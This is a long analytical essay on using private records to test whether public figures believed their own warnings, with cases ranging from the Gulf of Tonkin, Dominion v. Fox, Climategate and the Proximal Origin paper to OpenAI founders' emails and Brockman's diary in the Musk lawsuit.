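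Officials who opposed an attack provide the best evidence that belief in Iraq's weapons programmes was sincere. On 22 July Hoon's private office sent him a summary of the views of most of his key advisers. They saw "no objective justification for a pre-emptive attack" and called the case for one "deeply flawed." Doubts about the weapons would have been their strongest argument, so they had every reason to mention any they had. But they wrote that Saddam "is developing weapons of mass destruction," though his programme was less advanced than Iran's or Libya's, and warned that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons against an invading army.

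Dearlove seems to have believed in the weapons too, even long after the search for them had failed. At a second private hearing of the Iraq Inquiry, in July 2010, he said he was "still sure in my own mind" that Iraq had loaded artillery rockets with the nerve agent VX. He had his service's reputation to defend, but his statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that he went to Downing Street in 2002 to report that the weapons did not exist. Blair's own assurances are weaker evidence, because he would have given them whether or not they were true. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Transcript* (2016), he told reporters that he had made his decision "in good faith on the information I had at the time."

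Slate extended its conclusion to the top leaders of both governments, but almost all of this evidence is British. According to the report of Dearlove's talks with Rice, the American view was that Iraq's continued development of WMD was not in doubt. Rice was speaking to the intelligence chief of an ally whose support her government wanted, so she had a reason to sound confident. Bush does not speak in the minutes. To find out whether he privately doubted that the weapons existed, an investigator would need records of what he said to Rice, Tenet or Cheney.

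## When have private records settled the question, and when have they misled?

Historians would like to hear what Bush said to Rice or Cheney in 2002. They can hear some of what President Lyndon Johnson said in private during an earlier war, because he recorded many of his telephone calls, including several on the day in August 1964 when he ordered the first open American air strikes on North Vietnam. Later disclosures from a television network, a climate research unit and a group of virologists contained lines that sounded at least as damning, but critics sometimes misread them.

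### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later, in his *Radio and Television Report to the American People Following Renewed Aggression* (1964), President Johnson said that the attack had been "repeated today by a number of hostile vessels attacking two U.S. destroyers" and announced air strikes in reply. On 7 August Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution almost unanimously, and Johnson later used it as his authority for the war in Vietnam. Historians now generally agree that the second attack never happened.

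The table shows who knew what on 4 August. It draws on the National Security Archive's *LBJ Tapes on the Gulf of Tonkin Incident* and an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (2008).

| Washington time | Who | What they said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 9:43 a.m. | Robert McNamara, defense secretary, to Johnson | A destroyer is "allegedly" to be attacked that night; they discuss retaliation |
| 11:00 a.m. | McNamara to Johnson | The destroyer is under torpedo attack |
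| 1:27 p.m. | Captain John Herrick, in command at the scene | Many reported contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful"; he suggests a "complete evaluation" before any further action |
| 4:08 p.m. | Admiral Ulysses Grant Sharp, Pacific commander, to McNamara | There is a "slight possibility" that no attack took place; he advises waiting |
| About 5 p.m. | McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff | They conclude that the attack was real |
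| 5:19 p.m. | Joint Chiefs | They send the order to bomb |
| 11:36 p.m. | Johnson | He tells the country about the attack |

Johnson agreed to the strikes over lunch with his advisers, and Herrick's doubts arrived during that lunch. Herrick then partly reversed himself. In a second message he said he was "certain that original ambush was bonafide," though he could not estimate how many boats had taken part.

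An intercepted North Vietnamese message seemed to confirm the attack. The National Security Agency (NSA), which monitors foreign communications, translated it as a report that the North Vietnamese had shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships." Two of the five reasons McNamara and the Joint Chiefs listed for believing in the attack came from this one translation.

The main private record of how the NSA handled its intercepts is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which agency historian Robert Hanyok published in the NSA's classified journal in 2001. According to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005), senior NSA officials tried to block the article's release, and The New York Times reported that they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq. The agency released it in December 2005,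 with more than 140 other documents.

Hanyok found that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night of 4 August salvaging two boats damaged in the fight on 2 August. American listeners had heard orders and position reports before the first attack, but nothing comparable two days later. The crucial translation had merged two messages, the first of which probably described the earlier battle. The listening post that made the intercept had written "two comrades," which someone at the NSA changed to "two ships."

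Hanyok attributes the first reports to honest mistakes but calls the summaries the NSA issued from late on 4 August "deliberately skewed," because they left out nearly 90 percent of the relevant intercepts. He found no memo planning this. In his view, the staff believed in the attack and explained away whatever contradicted it. In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy and records, accepts that there was no attack but denies that anyone withheld intelligence. He points out that the doubt over "comrades" and "ships" reached Johnson himself. Neither man claims that the NSA told Johnson on 4 August that the attack had not happened.

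Johnson soon had doubts. A few days later, according to the Pentagon historian Edward Drea, he told a State Department official that the sailors "were just shooting at flying fish." In September, in a remark quoted by Truthout, he reminded McNamara that they had "concluded maybe they hadn't fired at all." Both remarks came after the speech, and the second describes a conclusion reached after the shooting was over, so neither proves that he lied, though writers often quote them as proof. Johnson probably believed in the attack when he announced it. An opinion article from ZNetwork argues that McNamara kept the doubts from him. McNamara did know of Sharp's doubts, and the speech mentioned no doubts, so at the least the government overstated how sure it was.

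A less famous recording is better evidence of deception. For months the United States had been directing secret South Vietnamese raids on the North Vietnamese coast. On 3 August McNamara told Johnson that boats had attacked two islands, firing about a thousand rounds, and that the presence of the *Maddox* soon afterwards had "undoubtedly led" the North Vietnamese "to connect the two events." Three days later, when a reporter asked whether he knew of any clashes between the two Vietnamese navies, McNamara answered, "No, none that I know of."

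McNamara was talking about the same raids on the recording and in his denial three days later, and nothing had happened in between to change his mind about them. He may have been protecting a covert operation rather than trying to frighten anyone. But the North Vietnamese already knew they were being shelled, so the denial mainly misled Americans. On the recording, McNamara proposed explaining the raids to Congress, and Johnson told him to brief a small group of its leaders quietly. The National Security Archive infers that McNamara's later denials followed Johnson's instructions.

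The omission also made North Vietnam look more aggressive than officials privately thought it was. On 4 August the CIA's director, John McCone, told Johnson at a meeting that the North Vietnamese were "reacting defensively to our attacks on their offshore islands." That night Johnson spoke of "open aggression on the high seas." The records thus suggest that officials were sincerely mistaken about whether the second attack took place, but deliberately exaggerated how unprovoked North Vietnam's actions were.

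### Dominion v. Fox News

After Donald Trump lost the 2020 presidential election, Fox News and Fox Business repeatedly aired claims that Dominion Voting Systems, a voting machine maker, had helped steal it. Dominion sued over statements in twenty broadcasts, Judge Eric Davis wrote in Delaware Superior Court's *US Dominion, Inc. v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2023). According to Insurance Journal's *Fox Judge Says It's 'CRYSTAL Clear' Election Claims Were False* (2023), Fox aired claims that Dominion rigged its software to take votes from Trump, paid officials to use its machines, and was founded in Venezuela to rig elections for Hugo Chávez.

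Many people at Fox privately thought the claims were nonsense. On 18 November 2020 the host Tucker Carlson wrote to a fellow host about Sidney Powell, a lawyer promoting them: "Sidney Powell is lying by the way. I caught her." The next day Rupert Murdoch, the company's chairman, watched Powell and Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani give a press conference and called it "really crazy stuff." Sean Hannity interviewed Powell on 30 November and later testified about her story, "I did not believe it for one second."

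Dominion obtained the messages in discovery, questioned the hosts and executives in depositions, and presented its selection to the court in filings such as *Dominion's Reply Brief in Support of Its Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023). Fox complained that Dominion had cherry-picked quotations and taken them out of context. But Fox had the same files and could reply with messages of its own, and many of the messages Dominion chose are hard to explain away. The senders named the person and the story they disbelieved, within days or weeks of the broadcasts. They wrote to colleagues who would have preferred to hear that they believed the claims, since Fox was losing viewers to a rival that embraced them. When a Fox reporter publicly fact-checked Trump's claims about Dominion, Carlson asked for her to be fired and complained that the share price was down.

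Even so, the famous private quotations do not all contradict what the same person said on air. On 19 November, the day after his message about Powell, Carlson told his viewers that she had never sent him any evidence. His programme was in the lawsuit because of an interview two months later, in which the businessman Mike Lindell attacked Dominion. Maria Bartiromo may have been more sincere than Hannity. A Fox executive wrote that she had "conspiracy theorists in her ear," which suggests that he thought others were fooling her. But the day before Bartiromo first interviewed Powell about Dominion, Powell forwarded her an email from a source who also wrote that the wind told her she was a ghost. Bartiromo conceded in her deposition that the email was nonsense.

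Under American law, a company like Dominion usually has to prove "actual malice" to win a case of this kind. The Supreme Court defined this in 1964 as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was, which has nothing to do with ill will. In 1968 the court added that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth, so a broadcaster who seriously doubted a claim and aired it anyway could meet the standard without being sure it was false. The plaintiff also has to show that the people responsible for each broadcast had this state of mind. Murdoch's disbelief alone would not prove what Bartiromo thought.

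On 31 March 2023 Davis ruled it "CRYSTAL clear" that none of the statements about Dominion was true. Fortune (2023) reported that he left the question of actual malice to a jury because neither side had made a convincing enough case to win that point without a trial. On 18 April, just before opening statements, Fox agreed to pay $787.5 million. It acknowledged the court's rulings that certain claims were false, but did not admit that anyone had known they were false at the time.

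Because the case settled, the jury never decided which hosts or producers had knowingly or recklessly aired falsehoods. The size of the payment is weak evidence on that question, because Fox also had reason to pay to keep Murdoch and his best-known presenters off the witness stand. Hannity's testimony is much better evidence, though it came nearly two years after the interview. The messages leave little doubt that influential people at Fox did not believe in a danger that the network kept presenting to its viewers.

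### Climategate

In 1999 the World Meteorological Organization put a graph on the cover of its annual climate statement. It showed temperatures over the past thousand years, with a steep rise at the end. That November Phil Jones of the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, who had prepared the graph, emailed colleagues about his method. WeatherWatch quotes him as saying he had used "Mike's Nature trick of adding in the real temps to each series," in one case "to hide the decline."

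Someone hacked the university's server and released more than a thousand emails in November 2009, shortly before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen. Jones wrote the line just after what was then the warmest year on record, so it cannot have been a confession that temperatures were falling and scientists were covering it up, as many sceptics believed.

The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings. As The Independent's *'Conspiracy theories finally laid to rest' by report on leaked climate change* explains, these estimates had long followed thermometer readings, but from about 1960 they fell while the thermometer readings rose. Jones removed the falling part of the line and substituted thermometer readings. He later said that by "trick" he had meant only a good way of doing something. The rest of his original sentence supports him because it describes the procedure,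 and this is stronger evidence than his later definition, since people accused of fraud would be expected to offer an innocent one. The divergence was also already public, because his colleagues had published it in *Nature* the year before.

The graph was still a poor piece of work. If tree rings failed to register the warming after 1960, they might also have missed warm periods in the Middle Ages, and readers of the cover could not see this reason for doubt. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) found the graph misleading because Jones had not made the cutting and splicing plain. Geoffrey Boulton, a member of the review team, told reporters that there had been no intention to mislead, since the document explained the true position elsewhere. But the word "hide" is hard to reconcile with complete innocence, and it suggests that Jones wanted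 a cleaner picture than his data gave him, even though he believed in the warming that the picture showed.

A second notorious email came from the American climate scientist Kevin Trenberth, who wrote in October 2009 that scientists "can't account for the lack of warming at the moment" and called this a travesty. He meant that instruments were not good enough to track where the planet's heat was going. His private statement matched his public one, since he had made the same complaint in a journal article earlier that year, but most people who were shocked by the email had not read the article.

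The review by Russell and colleagues was the last of five to report by July 2010, according to the blog Scholars and Rogues (2010). It concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt, and the other four found no scientific misconduct. Russell's team also built its own temperature record from public data in about two days and got a similar result. This is evidence about whether the warming was real, not about anyone's sincerity. But The Washington Times (2010) reports that the review also found that Jones had pushed others to delete emails that might help sceptics, and criticised the university as "unhelpful" when people requested information. The push for selective deletion makes the surviving record less reassuring.

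The inquiries had weaknesses too. In *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for a group that opposes much climate policy, Andrew Montford argues that they were hurried and not independent enough. He complains, among other things, that the Royal Society let the research unit suggest which papers a review panel should read. If so, the accused helped choose the evidence, which is a selection effect, just as a hacker's choice of emails is.

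Later releases were a better test. The hacker published about 5,000 more emails in 2011 and in 2013 gave sceptical bloggers the password to some 220,000 others. None of the emails they published became as notorious as "hide the decline." Hostile readers searched the scientists' emails and found no admission that they were exaggerating, which is fairly good evidence that the scientists believed their warnings.

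### The "Proximal Origin" paper

On 17 March 2020 Kristian Andersen and four other scientists published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote that the virus behind Covid-19 was not "a purposefully manipulated virus," and added, "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible." They also said it was "currently impossible to prove or disprove" the various theories of its origin. Politicians and journalists often cited the paper as having ruled out a laboratory leak. As in the ExxonMobil case, critics allege understatement, saying that the scientists played down a danger they took seriously.

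In private they had taken a laboratory origin very seriously. On 31 January Andersen emailed Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease official, that some of the virus's features "(potentially) look engineered," though he added that opinions could still change. In early February he messaged his co-authors on Slack that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely" because researchers in Wuhan, where the outbreak began, were already doing that kind of work. On 4 February Jeremy Farrar, head of the medical research charity the Wellcome Trust, reported that another author, Edward Holmes, was "60:40" in favour of a laboratory origin.

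Journalists obtained some of the emails through freedom-of-information requests in 2021. A U.S. House committee obtained the Slack messages, which became public in July 2023. The committee's Republican majority called the paper a cover-up and alleged that Fauci had prompted it to discredit the laboratory theory. Andersen and his co-author Robert Garry testified that they had changed their minds as evidence came in, particularly the finding that a pangolin coronavirus shared a feature of the new virus that had looked suspicious. They described this change of mind as ordinary science.

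The January messages fit well with Andersen later changing his mind. He had said in advance that he might, and the pangolin data appeared in the weeks before publication. The "friggin' likely" message, which critics quote most often, is therefore weak evidence of what he believed six weeks later.

Two less colourful messages are harder to explain. On 2 February Andrew Rambaut, another author, wrote that accusing China of even an accidental release would cause an uproar. He suggested saying that they could not distinguish natural evolution from an escape and were content to ascribe the virus to natural processes. Andersen agreed that this was reasonable, although he disliked mixing politics with science. The exchange shows they were thinking about the political effect of their conclusion before they had settled on it. On 16 April, a month after the paper appeared, Andersen wrote that he was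 "still not fully convinced that no culture was involved," meaning that someone might have grown the virus in laboratory cells.

Andersen's April message is difficult to reconcile with a public statement that no laboratory scenario of any type was plausible. If he had changed his mind by March, he had at least partly changed it back by April. The message does not show that he secretly believed in a leak, because someone can consider a theory unlikely without being fully convinced that it is false. Most likely, he and his co-authors had come to favour a natural origin and sounded surer of it in print than he was.

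The messages cannot show where the virus came from. American intelligence agencies have disagreed about it, and in 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but the group could not rule out a laboratory leak without data China had not shared.

### What makes a private record strong evidence

McNamara's denial and Hannity's interview are stronger cases than Jones's "hide the decline" partly because outsiders need little background to understand them. Jones was using shorthand with colleagues who knew which data he meant, and a reader who did not know could easily think he meant a different decline.

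When a private remark was made matters more than how shocking it is. Johnson joked about flying fish too long after his speech for the joke to show what he believed when he gave it. Andersen's early Slack messages don't show what he believed in March either, because he wrote them too far in advance. McNamara, by contrast, had only three days to change his mind, and no new information. Andersen's mild remark in April adds so much to his excited ones in February because it shows he had doubts after the paper as well as before it.

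Access to the rest of the record matters too. Trenberth's email misled people because it circulated without his article. The rest of McNamara's call on 3 August makes his later denial look worse. People with opposite interests could search the Fox and climate files. On the Gulf of Tonkin, the public waited four decades for the NSA's study, and the original Vietnamese text of the message that persuaded McNamara is still missing from the agency's archives.

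## Did OpenAI's founders privately believe their public warnings?

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015. Musk left the board in 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman, who were still running OpenAI, of betraying the nonprofit he had helped fund. Both sides published early emails that supported their case, and discovery produced Brockman's private diary.

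In the emails that the two sides published, no founder admits to doubting that AI is dangerous, but this does not show that they all believed their public warnings. Most of these emails went to or came from Musk, who was paying for the project and already feared AI, so Altman's emails are weak evidence of what Altman really thought. A few messages that told Musk things he did not want to hear are better evidence. Private and public statements differ most clearly on how openly OpenAI would share its research, and on that subject the founders were more worried in private.

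### What they told the public

Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote two blog posts about the dangers of AI in early 2015. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He wrote that an engineered virus was more certain to arrive but less likely to kill everyone. In the second, a week later, he called on governments to regulate the technology. Musk sounded at least as alarmed. Clancy (2017), in *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*, recalls him calling AI the "biggest existential threat" to humankind.

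OpenAI's launch post of 11 December 2015 was much calmer. The founders wrote that human-level AI could do enormous good, and that it was hard to imagine how much damage it might do "if built or used incorrectly." Three days earlier, Musk had told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent," and Brockman wanted the message to appeal to AI researchers. Many researchers considered such fears far-fetched, so a stronger warning might have put them off.

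The result therefore depends on which public text the investigator compares with the private ones. Altman might sound less worried in his private emails than on his blog, which would suggest exaggeration, but more worried than in OpenAI's launch post, which would suggest understatement.

| Claim | In public | In private | Gap | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten humanity | Altman, February 2015: "probably the greatest threat" to its existence | Altman, November 2015: wants a veto on technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity" | 9 months | Broadly |
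| Governments should regulate AI | Altman, March 2015: they should | Altman, May 2015: the lab would "aggressively support all regulation" | 12 weeks | Yes |
| The main danger is who controls AI | Musk, August 2016: the biggest risk lies with the people who set its goals | Musk, February 2016: fears DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" | 6 months | Mostly |
| OpenAI will share its research | OpenAI, December 2015: researchers "strongly encouraged to publish" | Sutskever, January 2016: "totally OK to not share the science" | 3 weeks | No |

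The private statements include no estimate of how likely a catastrophe was. To check whether Altman believed AI was the greatest threat, an investigator would need a private statement in which he compared it with engineered viruses or nuclear war. The published emails can help show whether he was worried, but not whether he exaggerated that worry in public.

### Altman's emails to Musk

Altman proposed the lab to Musk by email on 25 May 2015. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a transcription of documents from the case by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, gives the email in full. Altman had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought "almost definitely not." If AI was coming anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would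 get start-up pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation."

People seldom ask whether they can stop something unless they think stopping it might be a good idea. The email is also consistent with the blog posts Altman had published three months before. But an ambitious man with no fear of AI could easily have written the same opening to a billionaire known to fear it. If 90 percent of sincere founders in Altman's position would have begun that way, and 80 percent of insincere ones, an investigator who initially saw a 20 percent chance that he was exaggerating should lower it only to about 18 percent.

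Altman's blog posts are slightly better evidence, because he published them before he made the pitch to Musk. But Musk could have read them too, and Altman may already have had him in mind.

On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, govern the lab. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* includes his advice on a letter about regulation that they had evidently discussed. He wanted to release it only after the lab was running, with a message implying that the project had made him think about how the world should constrain AI. He offered to leave Musk's name off the letter and suspected that more people would support it once it was out.

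This was a plan to manage appearances, because the message would have presented his interest in regulation as a result of founding the lab, when he had already called for regulation in March. The plan also suggests he thought rules could wait for a good moment. But he may have expected the letter to carry more weight from someone who was building the technology. Either way, the email shows how he hoped to influence people and contains little about the size of the danger.

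Altman made his most concrete private proposal on 20 November 2015, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published in its answer to Musk's lawsuit. He planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He also wanted to refer to the rule in the researchers' employment contracts, and he copied in his lawyer. A binding rule has more drawbacks for its proposer than a sympathetic remark, since it could delay publications and annoy recruits. However, the founders would largely have held the veto themselves, because the planned board consisted of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders whom they would elect. Musk replied about stock and corporate structure and did not mention the bylaw.

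Altman had other reasons to talk about safety. In June he told Musk that Musk's public support alone would probably be "really helpful for recruiting." On the day of the launch he warned that DeepMind, the AI lab Google had bought the year before, was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers," and asked to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An hour later he reported that the staff felt great and were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. A reputation for caring about humanity helped OpenAI compete for people who could earn more elsewhere, and would have done so whether or not Altman's concern was sincere.

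Musk's complaint in August 2024 accused Altman of preying on Musk's concern about the existential dangers of AI. The lawsuit gave Musk's lawyers a reason to look for proof that Altman didn't believe his own warnings. If they had found a message in which Altman joked to Brockman about exploiting Musk's fears, they would almost certainly have used it, so the absence of any such message from the published papers counts in Altman's favour.

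The absence of mockery in Altman's available messages is weaker evidence than it would be if everything he said had been searched. Altman didn't put everything in writing. In December 2018 he told Musk that he was happy to discuss fundraising and hardware but "would prefer not to put either of those in email." If he was that careful about discussing money, he probably would also have avoided mocking Musk, his largest donor, in writing.

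### Musk's fear of DeepMind

Musk had less reason to flatter anyone, since he was the one giving the money. He donated $38 million to OpenAI early on, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

On 22 February 2016, Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was "causing me extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if the company won. This is consistent with sincere fear, but Musk was answering Brockman's question about how much to offer new researchers, and he was arguing for higher pay. Three days earlier, he had told his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. In the same email, he wrote that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors." He may have privately believed the 10 percent figure, or he may have deliberately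 estimated high.

Musk also used extreme language when he was discouraging people. In December 2018, after leaving the board, he told the founders that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to Google was "0%. Not 1%." He seems to have habitually overstated things in private, so his vivid language about DeepMind is a poor measure of his exact beliefs. This habit also makes it harder to argue that he exaggerated specially for the public. In the same email, he wrote that humanity's future was "unfortunately" in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI blacked out. By then he was no longer raising money or recruiting for OpenAI, although he was planning to develop AI at Tesla.

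In these private emails, he worried mainly about who would control AI and less about a machine turning on everyone by itself. He made a roughly similar point in an interview for a Werner Herzog film, saying that the biggest risk was not an AI with a will of its own but one that followed "the will of people that establish its utility function," or the goal it pursues (Fortune, 2016). His example was an investor whose AI starts a war to increase the value of a portfolio. He said that a badly chosen goal could end badly even if the intentions behind it were good.

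Musk's earlier phrase "biggest existential threat" covers more than a company using AI to rule the world, which would be a disaster but would not necessarily kill anyone. Private fear of DeepMind therefore supports his warnings about concentrated power better than a prediction of extinction.

In April 2016, a *New York Times* researcher asked for Musk's response after Mark Zuckerberg called his fears "hysterical." Musk emailed his chief of staff a measured paragraph that described powerful technology as a double-edged sword and said no single company or person should control AI. The email was a press statement, so it belongs with his public statements, even though it sat in his private mailbox for years.

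Musk's latest message dates from February 2023, when Altman texted him that he was "my hero" but that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake" (Fortune, 2026). The next month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and, according to OpenAI, started xAI. He may have believed the warning and wanted to build a safer rival, as he had tried to do in 2015, or he may have wanted a pause so that he could catch up. His text to Altman fits both explanations, since it gave a noble reason for attacking a company he was about to compete with.

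### How open was OpenAI meant to be?

On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his co-founders an email from a sender whose name is blacked out. The sender had seen Musk, Altman and their colleagues giving interviews "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI," meaning letting anyone use and modify the programs. The sender warned that this might make the world less safe and linked to a blog post explaining why.

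Sutskever answered within the hour. He first restated the post's argument, which assumes a "hard takeoff," a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities. If that happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of computing power to build a dangerous system. His own view was that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the technology came nearer. He said the company's name meant that everyone should share in the benefits, and that it was fine not to share the science. For the time being, though, he thought sharing everything was right "for recruitment purposes." Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

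Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had given a different impression in its launch post, which said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In his 8 December draft of the post's opening, Musk had written that the company's philosophy was to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible." He wrote "Yup" 25 days later on the same subject, and nothing suggests that he had learned anything new in between, apart from an argument that Sutskever had already accepted.

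OpenAI intended to publish at first, and it did. In Mearsheimer's terms, the founders were concealing rather than lying. They left out that they expected the openness to end and that it was partly a way to hire people.

The founders did not hide for long that OpenAI might share less of its research later. In March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for a fact-checker at *Wired*, and Musk approved them. Brockman wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology." In its public charter of April 2018, OpenAI also predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Neither the answers nor the charter mentions recruitment.

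The omission made AI sound safer, because readers of the launch post would not have learned that Sutskever thought some research would be too dangerous to publish. A founder who wanted to frighten the public could have publicized his argument. The email is also hard to explain as flattery, because Sutskever was defending eventual secrecy to a man who had been praising openness in interviews. Rivalry with Google gave him a second reason to want secrecy, but OpenAI was then a nonprofit with nothing to sell.

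In his first lawsuit, filed in February 2024, Musk complained that OpenAI was keeping the design of its GPT-4 model secret. The following week, OpenAI published the exchange, including his "Yup", to show that he had agreed to secrecy all along, not to address whether the founders were frightened.

### The argument over an "AGI dictatorship"

By 2017 the founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In July Sutskever told Musk that in as little as four years, with the right algorithm, an overnight experiment might have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI." He also expected AI to have "completely solved" robotics within three years. In the same email, which OpenAI has published in full, he asked for more than eight times as many processors. The email shows great private faith in the technology, or at least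 a willingness to express it to a funder, but hardly any fear.

Negotiations over a for-profit company that summer produced stronger evidence. Musk wanted a majority stake and initial control. On 28 August his liaison to OpenAI, Shivon Zilis, told him that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable point seemed to be an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, and he replied that this was "very annoying."

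In September the founders discussed what sort of company to create. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes of a call in which Sutskever proposed that the company's mission could be "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI." "Ex risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Musk said that this sounded better, although he may have been agreeing with Sutskever's preference for a single company bound to its mission.

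Sutskever's phrase is suggestive because he seems to have used it unprompted. But he introduced it as "one formulation" while drafting a mission statement, which is a public text even when founders are still discussing it in private. Earlier in the call, Musk had said it was "absolutely vital" to tell the story without losing the moral high ground.

On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They said the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship," and argued that it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator. Nine minutes later Musk replied, "This is the final straw," and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

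This email is much better evidence than Altman's first pitch, because its senders risked losing their main source of money. They said they had been afraid to raise the issue. They also claimed to want Musk so badly that they would give up equity and make themselves easy to fire.

The two founders also had selfish reasons to resist Musk. If they simply wanted to keep their company, they would have needed a respectable objection, and Musk already took the danger of dictatorship seriously. They had raised an earlier version of the objection in August, before the talks collapsed, which makes it less likely that they invented it, but they were already bargaining with him then. Most likely, they believed the argument and it also suited them.

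The email's writers also admitted that they had been "careless" about what control of AGI would mean for the world, because "it seemed so hubristic" to think seriously about success. They said they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. If that is true, they worked on AGI for some time without fully imagining that they would build it. People can sincerely hold a belief in this way without acting on it, and someone comparing their private and public statements would still judge them candid.

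It is also the only one of these emails in which colleagues question Altman's motives directly. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They said they could not understand why he wanted to be chief executive and that his stated reasons had changed. But they credited him with having "stood his ground" on the long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore it. His closest collaborators questioned his motives in 2017, but they did not say that he doubted the danger.

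The two published copies of this exchange differ slightly. In the Internal Tech Emails copy, the founders consider their commitment "given the non-solicit agreement," while OpenAI's copy reads "even the non-solicit agreement." OpenAI's copy also timestamps Altman's reply that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit to the same minute as Musk's angry reply, but in the court's version Altman sent it the next morning. These errors don't affect the argument about dictatorship, but they are a reason to check a litigant's blog against the filed exhibit.

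On January 31, 2018, while trying to keep Musk involved, Brockman emailed him that OpenAI should put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions. He added, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." This is the plainest statement of the extinction risk in the published emails, and it appears under the heading "Moral high ground," which Brockman called "our biggest tool." He wrote that they needed to "communicate" their refusal to race at any cost, describing it as both a principle and a publicity strategy.

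Brockman also wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes," within three years. On its face, this is the strongest sign in the emails that a founder was not very alarmed in private, since someone who expects to solve a problem by 2021 has less to fear from it. But he was trying to win over a donor who had said that same day that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure," so he had good reason to sound confident and may have been more frightened than he admitted.

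### Brockman's diary

Brockman's diary is the most private record in the OpenAI case, because he had no donor or colleague to impress when he wrote it. Musk's lawyers quoted lines from 6 November 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever were considering Musk's terms for continuing as a nonprofit. In January 2026 OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking and published longer passages, with the lawyers' quotations highlighted.

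Some of the quotations look better for OpenAI in context, and others look worse. The lawyers cited "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" as proof of a secret plan. A B-corp is a for-profit company with a public mission. In the full passage, Sutskever tells Altman that his preferences are "not set in stone" and that he could be happy in a nonprofit, and Brockman adds that it is unclear how they would get to a B-corp. The passage still shows a preference for a B-corp, but it looks less like evidence of a plan.

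OpenAI has a better case on the second quotation. Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," because if they created a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie." He was working out what he could honestly tell Musk. Someone who had decided to deceive Musk is unlikely to have objected that the statement would be a lie.

The next line is more damaging to Brockman when quoted in full. He predicted a nasty fight if they went for-profit, and wrote that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting to do it. Musk's lawyers ended the quotation there, but Brockman's sentence continued "just without him." OpenAI's longer excerpt also contains "the true answer is that we want him out." The company may have published that remark because its lawyers knew Musk already had it.

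In the last passage the lawyers quoted, Brockman wrote in his diary that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and called this "pretty morally bankrupt." Musk's side treated the passage as a confession, although Brockman was objecting to the idea. The passage follows notes of a meeting at which Musk had encouraged Brockman and his colleagues to try raising money as a nonprofit. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, after Musk had left. The company says he told them as he left to pursue their own path to raising billions.

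Missing context matters more in the September call notes. Musk's filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour, but his lawyers had left out the most important words. In the notes, he asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor," and names two kinds of for-profit company.

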